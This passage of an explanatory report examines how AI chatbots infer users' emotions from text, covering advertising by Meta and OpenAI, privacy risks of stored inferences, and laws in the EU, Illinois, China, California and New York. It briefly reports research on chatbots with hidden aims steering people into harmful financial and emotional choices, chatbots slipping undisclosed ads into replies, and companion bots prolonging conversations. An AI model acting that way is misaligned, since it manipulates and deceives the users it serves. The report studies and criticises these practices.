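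Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review process. The document is therefore good evidence that Facebook staff presented mood inference to an advertiser, but not that anyone was shown an advertisement because of their inferred mood.

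People explain their problems to chatbots in full sentences, which gives advertising platforms much more information about them. Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements from 16 December 2025. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month at the time. Instagram's privacy policy changed on that date (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Users can adjust their advertising preferences but cannot opt out of having their conversations used this way, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025).

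Meta excludes some subjects from ad targeting. PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December* lists religious and political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, but not mood. A conversation about depression would presumably count as health, but one about a disappointing purchase or a lonely weekend might not.

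OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Japan and several other countries by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system uses the "context and intent" of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user.

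OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that it does not optimise for time spent. It also says that advertisements cannot appear near discussions of personal health, mental health or politics. Like Meta's rules, these don't clearly cover ordinary unhappiness. The "context" of the message about the third faulty replacement could include the fault, the customer's wish for a better product, and her embarrassment.

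OpenAI selects advertisements partly by their expected "outcomes", so its system could in principle learn which ones succeed after a message that shows embarrassment, without labelling the emotion. There is no good public evidence that it does this, or that Meta selects advertisements by mood. Both companies acknowledge using the content of conversations to choose advertisements, which is a much weaker claim than selecting them by mood, but that content still includes a great deal of personal material.

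Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reported in October that ChatGPT's advertising can also target people through their contact details, which does not require inferring emotion. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes advertisements appearing in conversations on unrelated subjects. This suggests that in August the system sometimes misjudged the topic, an easier task than identifying a mood.

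A chatbot could do more than the companies say theirs do. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes research on chatbots that work undisclosed, personalised advertisements into their replies. Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions. An undisclosed advertisement would meet the definition of manipulation more easily than a labelled one below the answer, because the user wouldn't know that anyone had paid for the advice. The research shows that chatbots can advertise this way, but not that ChatGPT or Meta AI does.

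Critics fear that commercial pressure will erode the current limits. *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an academic commentary from the University of Sydney, calls OpenAI's commitments vague and easy to reinterpret, and notes that the company expects to spend $115 billion more than it earns over five years. This pressure is a reason to watch whether OpenAI changes its commitments, such as its promise not to optimise for time spent, but it is not evidence that the company has broken them.

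### Whether targeting by mood works

Tailoring a message to someone's mood is useful only if it persuades them more than a good generic message would, and there is little evidence that it can. Research on other kinds of tailoring is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Matz and others found that messages matched to psychological traits were more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages added little to generic ones that were already persuasive. Traits and political views are also more stable than moods, which may have changed by the time an advertisement appears.

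Shen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and others in which chatbots given hidden aims steered people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Those given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. If that holds more widely, concealing the aim may matter more than choosing the best emotional appeal.

Errors in recognition reduce the benefit further. Take the 1,000 invented customer messages used earlier, of which the software labelled 40 as embarrassed and was right about 20. For simplicity, treat the annotators' labels as the truth. Suppose a generic offer for an extended warranty persuades 5% of all customers. An offer written for embarrassed customers persuades 8% of them but only 4% of everyone else, because it puts other people off. If p is the precision of the label, the tailored offer does better among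 the flagged customers only if

0.08p + 0.04(1 − p) > 0.05

which means that p must be above 0.25. At the software's precision of 0.50, the tailored offer persuades 6% of the 40 flagged customers, or 2.4 people on average, instead of 2.0. The gain is 0.4 sales for every 1,000 messages. With perfect recognition, it would be only 1.5, because just 50 of the customers are embarrassed. If the precision were 0.19, as BERT's was for disappointment, the company would sell more by sending everyone the generic offer.

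These figures leave out the effect of annoying people, but they also show why a company might try anyway. On a large platform, 0.4 extra sales per 1,000 messages would come to 40,000 extra sales per 100 million messages. The company would not need to be right about any particular customer, and it could test whether the offer worked by sending it to a random half of the people flagged.

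## Privacy when feelings are inferred and not disclosed

Privacy usually concerns information that a person has shared or that someone has observed, but emotion recognition can produce information that was neither shared nor observed. The customer with the third faulty replacement told the shop that she felt stupid. If the shop's software then records "low self-esteem", the shop holds a claim about her that she never made. If the claim is true, the shop has learned something she did not choose to reveal and may not have noticed herself. If it is false, the shop has recorded an error under her name.

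### From a message to a record

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's memory, which stores what a person has said, from inference, which adds conclusions the person did not state. Someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email may not mention her relationship with her manager, but a model can make a plausible guess about it.

In practice, inferred and disclosed feelings are often stored together. ChatGPT's memory consists of notes about the user that can shape later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes from 80 people who had requested their own data and donated it. ChatGPT had written 96% of the notes without a detectable request from the user. About half of the notes (52%) described the user's psychology, mostly wishes and goals. Emotions appeared in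 14% of these psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes. One note recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analyzed 12,112 notes from 766 users and found that about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 84 notes contained highly sensitive details, such as a mental health crisis, trauma or financial distress, but these belonged to 46 users (6%). Both analyses used language models to sort the notes, so the figures are approximate. The figures also come from ChatGPT's older system, which kept separate notes. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a system that updates memories in the background from past chats, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*.

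A company that stores an inference may reuse it in another product, sell it or lose it in a breach, and a court may demand it. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, point out that chat logs already reach researchers and public datasets, and that companies have kept them under court orders and prepared them for advertising. Whoever shares the logs usually removes names and other explicit identifiers first.

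Zaman and Garimella took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which people described their own demographic traits. A language model could still infer users' country with an F1 of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age group with 0.51. These traits are not emotions, but the result shows that a model can infer personal information even after people's own statements about it are removed.

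Emotion labels make a leaked log easier to exploit, because a thief could search it for everyone marked "depressed". But deleting the labels offers limited protection if the company keeps the messages. Garimella's analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10, so anyone who obtained the messages could cheaply label them again.

### What months of labels can suggest

One sad message is weak evidence about a person, but many together can be stronger. Suppose that 10% of an app's users are depressed. In any given week, the software labels a depressed user as sad with a probability of 30%, and anyone else with a probability of 15%. (These figures are invented.) A user's odds of being depressed start at 1 to 9. Each sad week multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.15, or 2, and each other week by 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. After one sad week, the probability of depression is only 18%. After 20 weeks,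 8 of them sad, the odds are

(1 ÷ 9) × 2⁸ × 0.82¹² ≈ 2.8

which is a probability of about 73%.

This calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are independent from week to week. But if it misreads someone's dry humour or dialect, it will probably do so every week. That person could also get 8 sad labels in 20 weeks, and the software would give them the same 73%. Collecting more data would make this error look more certain, because averaging only reduces random errors.

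Combining emotion labels with message topics allows more specific guesses. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about prenatal vitamins and cots, and the software labels her messages as joyful. Then the questions stop, and the software labels her messages as sad for the next month. She has never mentioned losing a pregnancy, but the sequence suggests it. An employer that scores workplace chat for emotion might see a man's annoyance rise for two months, then vanish just as he starts writing handover notes, and infer that he plans to resign.

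Either guess could be wrong. The woman may have found a better app for her pregnancy questions and may be grieving for her father, and the man's project may simply be ending.

### How well models infer mental health from chats

Evidence from real conversations suggests that guesses about undisclosed feelings are often poor. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the histories of 766 people with their answers to a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms devoted more of their conversations to mental health (5.7%, against 3.1% for the others) and held more of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). Any single exchange could look ordinary, and the pattern was visible only across the whole history.

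These average differences were little help in identifying individuals. The best language-based classifier had a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.49, which implies that it flagged about 280 people, of whom about 95 had the symptoms. Flagging people at random would have given a precision of 0.25. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the method is too weak for screening. The method only counted words by category, though, so a language model that read the conversations might do better.

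Models can infer much more when people come to talk about their mental health. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people seeking support from a chatbot. Each simulated person had a profile from a US health survey and instructions not to volunteer private details. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and guessed any of 21 attributes it found evidence for.

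| Attribute | Conversations with a guess | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 234 | 95% |
| Severity of depression | 206 | 73% |
| How often the person felt depressed | 152 | 51% |
| All 21 attributes | 240 | 76.5% |

These figures probably overstate the risk to real users' mental health information, because Claude's characters revealed more about their symptoms than real people do. GPT-5.4 found evidence about the severity of depression in 86% of the invented conversations but only 27% of the real counselling transcripts. The real transcripts contained more information about other subjects. In 28% of them, the model found enough evidence to guess whether the client was pregnant, which it never did in the invented conversations. Many of those guesses may have been "not pregnant", and the researchers had no records to check them against.

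### How users judge the inferences

People do not necessarily object to being understood. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that inferred things about a person from their recent ChatGPT conversations and showed which messages had led to each inference. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States rated a total of 215 inferences, about 12 each. Participants picked half of their inferences themselves, and the tool selected the other half as especially sensitive. They then discussed and sketched the limits they would want.

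The 18 participants were generally more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average and considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

| Participants' view of the inference | Number | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
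| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman learned that the tool had inferred she might be socially isolated. She did not dispute it, but she had not expected that anyone could work it out from her chats. Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant said that someone who uses ChatGPT for work may see no reason for it to keep notes on their family or feelings.

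Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the study cannot show which mattered more.

The participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have inferences about passing situations expire. Several wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with outsiders. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that a single opt-out switch doesn't address this range of concerns.

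These results are exploratory because the study had only 18 participants, most of them very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, not OpenAI's own records, and nobody used them to make a decision about the participants. People might be less comfortable if an insurer had the same inferences.

### When a signal moves to a new purpose

Miranda Bogen's main concern is that a company can reuse a signal in other parts of its product without users expecting or agreeing to it, as she told Scientific American when commenting on the frustration patterns in Claude Code. She said older internet platforms used small behavioural cues to shape what people saw and how the platforms categorised them.

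Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* explains why she expects chatbots to follow social media's path. Once a company has personal data, reusing it costs little. Investors want revenue, and users find it harder to leave a chatbot that knows them well for a competitor. Someone may also use one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting, which different services once kept separate. Bogen asks what would stop the assistant from using all of this when it later negotiates with a life insurer for the same person.

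This is a prediction based on incentives and past behaviour, and the leaked code does not show that Anthropic reused its signal. The risk depends heavily on whether a label stays linked to a person. Labels linked to user identifiers, like those in OpenAI's research on emotional use of ChatGPT, could become a profile, which would be hard to build from a count of frustrated messages per software release.

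Reuse can also make tolerable errors harmful. False alarms in a frustration signal matter little when a company uses it only to compare software releases, but if the company later used the signal to decide whose account to suspend, each error would affect a particular person.

### Good listeners, benefits and averages

Inferring emotions within a conversation can reasonably be defended on the grounds that any good listener does it. A support agent who noticed a customer's embarrassment and replied kindly would not have invaded her privacy, and neither would a chatbot. But a stored label lacks the limits of such an exchange. The agent will probably forget the customer by next week and cannot search a million other conversations for embarrassed people. If the agent misunderstands her, she can see that from the reply and say so.

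Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy.

Users benefit from some records. A woman who has lost a pregnancy may be glad that a chatbot remembers and doesn't ask about the baby. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, people were much more comfortable with inferences they found useful (a correlation of 0.61), and one participant compared seeing them to reading a journal. However, a benefit from one use does not justify every other use. The woman gains nothing if the same note affects an insurance quote.

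A third defence is that averages harm nobody. This is often right for large groups, but averages for small groups can reveal individuals. Suppose an employer sees only the average anger score for each team, and a team of five scores 0.30. A sixth person joins, the others' scores stay the same, and the average rises to 0.40. The newcomer's score must be

6 × 0.40 − 5 × 0.30 = 0.90

Refusing to report on small teams would help, but the employer could make the same calculation for a larger team if the reported averages were precise enough. Averages can also mislead people making decisions about whole groups. If the software overestimates anger in one dialect, a report on a neighbourhood where many people speak it will also overestimate anger, however many people it covers.

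### Why false inferences also harm

A false inference can harm someone even though the company has not learned the truth, because people will treat her according to what they believe about her. An employer who wrongly thinks a worker is about to resign may pass her over for promotion, and she may never learn why.

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, inaccurate inferences that made people uncomfortable (22 of 215) were more common than accurate ones that did (15). When one participant pasted in a job description, the tool treated its details as facts about the participant. It also inferred a habit from another person's one-off request. A tool that infers emotions could make a similar mistake by labeling a novelist suicidal because of what a character says.

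Errors can also mainly affect particular groups. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, such as the assumption that people who discuss technical subjects are men.

People can't correct a label they never see. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes a prompt that got ChatGPT to output its hidden summary of Willison's past conversations. The summary listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good "interaction quality" and 9 as bad, but didn't identify the nine or explain why they were rated bad.

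Some of the people affected do not use the chatbot. Garimella found identifying details about other people, such as spouses, children and coworkers, in the notes of 205 of the 766 users. *When your AI reads someone else's messages too* (2026), an opinion piece in the Jerusalem Post, describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages. The plugin needs permission from the user but not from the people who wrote the other messages, and nobody notifies them.

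An emotion label can be hard to dispute even when the person it describes can see it. A customer can prove her address with a bill, but she has no document to show that she wasn't angry when she wrote a message. To correct the label, she might also have to tell the company what she did feel, which would give it more personal information.

### Protections and their limits

Developers cannot easily stop a chatbot from inferring feelings, because there may be no separate step to switch off. An instruction to ignore emotions might change the tone of the reply, but it would not reliably remove information about the user's feelings from the model's internal activations. Companies have much more control over what they record and how they use it.

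The strongest protection is to keep neither the messages nor the emotion labels, since nobody can steal, sell or demand a record that does not exist. But the chatbot then loses information that users want it to keep, including earlier warning signs of suicide. An auditor would also find it harder to check whether the software misreads some groups more than others.

Processing messages on the user's device keeps them away from the company. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Apple processes what it can on the device and sends harder requests to servers designed so that Apple cannot read the content. This limits how much history Apple can use for personalisation, and it does not cover requests users choose to send to another company's chatbot. Local processing also gives little protection if the device sends the result elsewhere. For example, a work laptop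 could analyse an employee's messages locally and report only the word "frustrated" to a manager.

Letting users see and edit inferences would address many of the concerns that Monteiro and colleagues' participants raised, but current controls are incomplete. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the memory summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but doesn't delete its source. To fully remove a saved memory, a user must delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies, and OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

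Deletion may be unreliable. Bogen's team tested several chatbots and found that some appeared to delete a memory but only stopped mentioning it. At least one reader could not reproduce this with ChatGPT. Seeing an inference can also be distressing. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study was distressed when her list reminded her of a difficult period of caring for someone while studying.

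Opting out depends on people knowing about the setting and using it. Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves past chats in place, and even with memory off, OpenAI may still use some context in rare, high-risk situations. Temporary chats create no memories, but users have to recognise that a conversation will be sensitive before it starts, and someone who begins by asking for a recipe may go on to describe a divorce.

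Warning people about revealing phrases before they send a message could help. University at Buffalo researchers used nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries to develop small models that could run on a phone and highlight such phrases (*Protecting Privacy as You Chat*, 2026). The work is preliminary, but people seem to need the help. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 people did only slightly better than chance at judging which personal attributes a model could infer from short texts. When they tried to rewrite the texts to prevent a particular inference, they succeeded 28% of the time.

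Software can do the rewriting instead. Dash and colleagues trained models to turn a message such as "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about how to quit, and more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. This works well for facts the chatbot does not need, but less well for feelings, because someone who writes "I can't stop crying" may want a reply to that and not to a general question about sadness.

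Warnings about individual messages also don't cover what messages reveal together over time. One request for a pasta recipe reveals almost nothing, but someone who asks for one at 3 a.m. every night for a month might be sleeping badly, and rewording the requests wouldn't hide their timing.

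## What the law forbids, ignores and requires

Few laws deal directly with emotion recognition from text. The EU's rules on emotion recognition cover inferences from faces, voices and other bodily signals, but not from written words. Illinois forbids therapists from letting software detect emotions, while China, California and New York require some chatbots to act on signs of distress.

### The EU's biometric line

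Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, so it could be read as covering an employer that scores the emotions in workplace chat. But elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the same limit to the ban for consistency, so they exclude, for example, software that analyses written text to determine an article's tone. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can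 settle the question.

On this reading, whether the ban applies depends on the type of signal, not on what the employer learns from it. An employer that infers anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing breaks the ban, because the Commission counts keystroke patterns as biometric, but one that infers it from the words she typed does not. A call centre may not track its agents' emotions through webcams and voice recognition, but the ban does not stop it from scoring their chat transcripts for emotion.

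The medical exception is narrow, so an employer may not use a camera to look for burnout or depression in staff, even to help them. The ban does not cover searching staff emails for the same signs, and it probably would not cover the mood classifier for Anthropic's employees in the leaked Claude Code source.

The Act's examples of emotions include embarrassment but not disappointment or disapproval. This probably makes little difference, because the list is open-ended and the Commission says a company can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban mentions only emotions, so it may not cover software that infers from an employee's face that he plans to resign.

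### Whether the reasons for the line apply to text

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give two main reasons for the ban. The first is weak science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and software that infers emotions is unreliable and generalises poorly. The second is that unequal power leaves workers and students vulnerable.

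Both reasons can apply to text. Classifiers often fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing, and their false detections of anger in African American English are the sort of discriminatory error the recitals warn about. And an employee can't easily refuse to use the company's chat system.

There are better arguments for treating text differently. People can reread and change a message before they send it, but they have less control over their faces and voices. A camera can record people who never chose to communicate with anyone. A ban that covered text would also be hard to apply to language models, which can respond to a writer's mood without a separate step that names it. Read literally, such a ban could stop an employer from giving staff an ordinary chatbot.

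These arguments support a narrower rule for text, but they don't support having no rule. A law could allow software to respond to an employee's mood during a conversation but forbid it from reporting that mood to her manager.

### What applies after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act permits other emotion recognition systems, such as software that checks customers' voices for anger, but classes them as high-risk, which brings additional requirements. In July 2026 the EU postponed those requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

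The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the same biometric definition applies to this duty.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from | Covers inference from typed words? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No, according to the Commission |
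| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Duty to tell people they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | It covers text chatbots, but the notice need not mention emotions |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | No |

The shop with the faulty replacements uses a chatbot that transfers customers to a human agent when their messages sound angry enough. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a call-centre system as high-risk if it makes the same decision from customers' voices. The shop's system is not high-risk on this ground, because it uses only typed words. Customers must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, but the AI Act does not require anyone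 to tell them that the chatbot scores their mood.

The draft guidelines treat companion chatbots similarly. Those that work through language are not specifically high-risk, but one that also infers emotions from voice or video calls might be.

### Manipulation without biometric data

The AI Act's two bans on manipulation can cover typed conversations because they don't require a system to use biometric data. One prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour. The other prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission says that using emotion recognition on customers could break these bans, with or without biometric data.

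The harm threshold probably excludes much of the influence described in the section on companion chatbots. A shopping assistant that exploits a customer's embarrassment to sell her a more expensive product would rarely cause significant harm, nor would a companion chatbot that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half. But a chatbot that pressured a despairing user into giving up treatment might cause harm serious enough to meet the threshold.

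The list of vulnerabilities does not include sadness or loneliness either, though a condition such as severe depression might count as a disability. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" covers a chatbot that learned to pressure people during training, if nobody designed the training for that purpose.

### When an inferred emotion is sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including inferences and false statements. If a shop stores "embarrassed" in a customer's record, that label is personal data whether it came from her voice or her typing. The shop needs a lawful basis for creating the label, must tell her how it uses her data, and cannot freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. She has a right to see the label and to have it corrected if it is wrong.

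Under the GDPR, a company may process some categories of data only with explicit consent or under another specific exception. These categories include health but not emotions. Health data includes any personal data that reveals something about a person's mental health. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if a protected characteristic can only be deduced from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the information need not be correct and that the company need not have been trying to obtain it.

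Under the GDPR, a label such as "annoyed about a delivery" is ordinary personal data, while "probably depressed" or "at risk of suicide" is almost certainly health data, even if the software is wrong. One "sad" label reveals very little about someone's health, but a company could use months of such labels to estimate how likely someone is to be depressed. Once it does so, it is probably processing health data. It is less clear whether the labels count as health data before then, because the GDPR sets no threshold for how probable a condition must be. An emotion can also reveal other sensitive information. Anger at a political party, for example, may reveal a political opinion.

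The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. The data must allow or confirm someone's unique identification, so software that only detects anger in a voice might not be processing biometric data by that definition.

Hungary's data protection authority took a similar approach in 2022, when it ruled against Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still found breaches of several key GDPR principles. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also said the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately, because of their subordinate position.

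The decision is useful evidence of how data protection law can apply to text. The authority did not need to classify the voice data as sensitive, so a regulator could use much of the same reasoning against a bank that scored chat messages for emotion. But this is one national decision about voices, and another regulator might consider text analysis less intrusive.

### Two bans that do cover text

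A 2024 EU directive gives people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps, stronger protection than the AI Act does. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it should cover a courier's typed messages to the platform's support team. The AI Act gives no equivalent protection to an office worker who sends a similar message to her employer.

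Illinois has a ban that covers therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025), the official record of the bill, gives 1 August 2025 as the date it took effect. The original bill did not mention emotions, and a committee added that ban in March 2025. The law forbids licensed professionals to let AI do any of four things:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- communicate therapeutically with clients
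- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- "detect emotions or mental states".

A professional can make an AI-written treatment plan lawful by reviewing it, but the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. The ban also isn't limited to biometric data, so it covers software that scores the emotions in a client's emails or session transcripts. The bill as introduced set a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

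The law does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Legislators removed physicians from the definition of a licensed professional, so the ban on detection appears not to apply to psychiatrists. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they need the client's consent for some uses that involve recording or transcribing sessions.

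The blogger levon003, who is not a lawyer, suggests in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that the ban could prevent mental health professionals who run online communities from using standard moderation filters, since some of these infer what a writer intends. The ban may also cover some summaries. If a language model summarizes a session transcript and writes that the client "seemed hopeless", it has arguably detected a mental state, even though the therapist asked only for a summary.

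The law also restricts therapists more than companion apps. In Illinois, nobody may offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, and a counsellor may not use software to look for despair in a client's messages. The same client's companion app may still infer feelings such as despair, as long as it does not claim to offer therapy.

### China's duty to respond

China has the most detailed requirements for companion chatbots. Its Interim Measures for human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, including by text. Customer service, work assistants and educational services are not covered if they do not involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

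If a provider discovers that a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or is facing a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A user who shows signs of excessive dependence must get a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also requires a usage-time reminder after every two hours of continuous use, whether or not the user seems dependent.

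The measures also ban psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their legitimate rights. Providers may not pander to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. Hinting that there is "one more thing" to say, which kept people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, would probably break this rule.

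Serious violations carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if they harm someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, so the authorities' power to shut down the service is a stronger deterrent.

An earlier draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have made emotion recognition itself compulsory. The table compares it with the final text.

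| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | Providers must be able to recognise users' states, and must assess their emotions and dependence | Providers must promptly identify safety risks to users |
| Extreme emotions | Take necessary measures to intervene | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Explicit talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
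| Services covered | Those offering emotional interaction | Those offering continuing emotional interaction |

Dropping the duty to assess emotions may matter less than it seems, because a provider can't respond to extreme emotions or dependence without some way of noticing them. The final measures also require providers with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to carry out safety assessments that cover how they identify users in extreme situations. A company might meet these requirements by watching only for severe cases, which would have been harder under the draft's general duty.

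Dropping the human takeover was probably sensible. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) cites the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

Singer and Sheehan also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing for deciding when a chatbot is interacting emotionally. A dialogue would qualify if it met two of three conditions: the system has active emotion recognition, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. The test would be hard to apply to a language model that responds to mood without a separate emotion detector. It would also give companies a reason not to build a detector that regulators could cite.

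### California and New York

California and New York have narrower requirements for companion chatbots. As passed in 2025, California's law (SB 243) requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal content, including referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year. New York's law, as passed, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm that users express. Neither law requires companies to assess ordinary sadness or emotional dependence.

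Singer and Sheehan explain that California lets users sue for damages and gives companies more freedom to choose their safeguards, while China relies on regulators and specifies more of the details. They add that both state laws are somewhat unclear about whether they cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for companionship. If the laws do cover these chatbots, the duty to look for suicidal thoughts applies to far more conversations.

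### When protecting people means monitoring everyone

A company that must respond to distress cannot predict which users will write something alarming, so it has to check everyone's messages, even though very few users are in danger and many of the messages it flags may be false alarms.

How intrusive this monitoring is depends on what the law requires companies to detect. A company can detect a statement like "I want to die" by checking each message as it arrives, without keeping a record. Dependence usually becomes visible only over weeks of use, so a company that must respond to it has a reason to keep a history of each person's behaviour and perhaps their moods. China's rules on dependence therefore give companies more reason to monitor people than the American rules on suicide do.

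A company that ran the same suicide detector in the EU would probably be processing health data, because a flag is an inference about the user's mental health. The company would then need explicit consent or another exception under the GDPR. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only when the person cannot give consent, so it is a poor fit for screening millions of people who can. In Illinois, a counsellor who exchanges messages with clients between sessions could not use the detector at all, although she may be better placed than a chatbot company to act on a warning.

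Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by regulating both whether companies look for distress and how they use what they find. For example, a law could require chatbots to respond to explicit signs of danger, forbid companies from using the resulting flags for advertising or insurance, and set a deadline for deleting them.

China's measures generally require providers to get consent before they share records of users' conversations with third parties, and separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from those records. Users can also delete their chat histories, but the measures set no deadline for a provider to delete its own record that someone was in distress.
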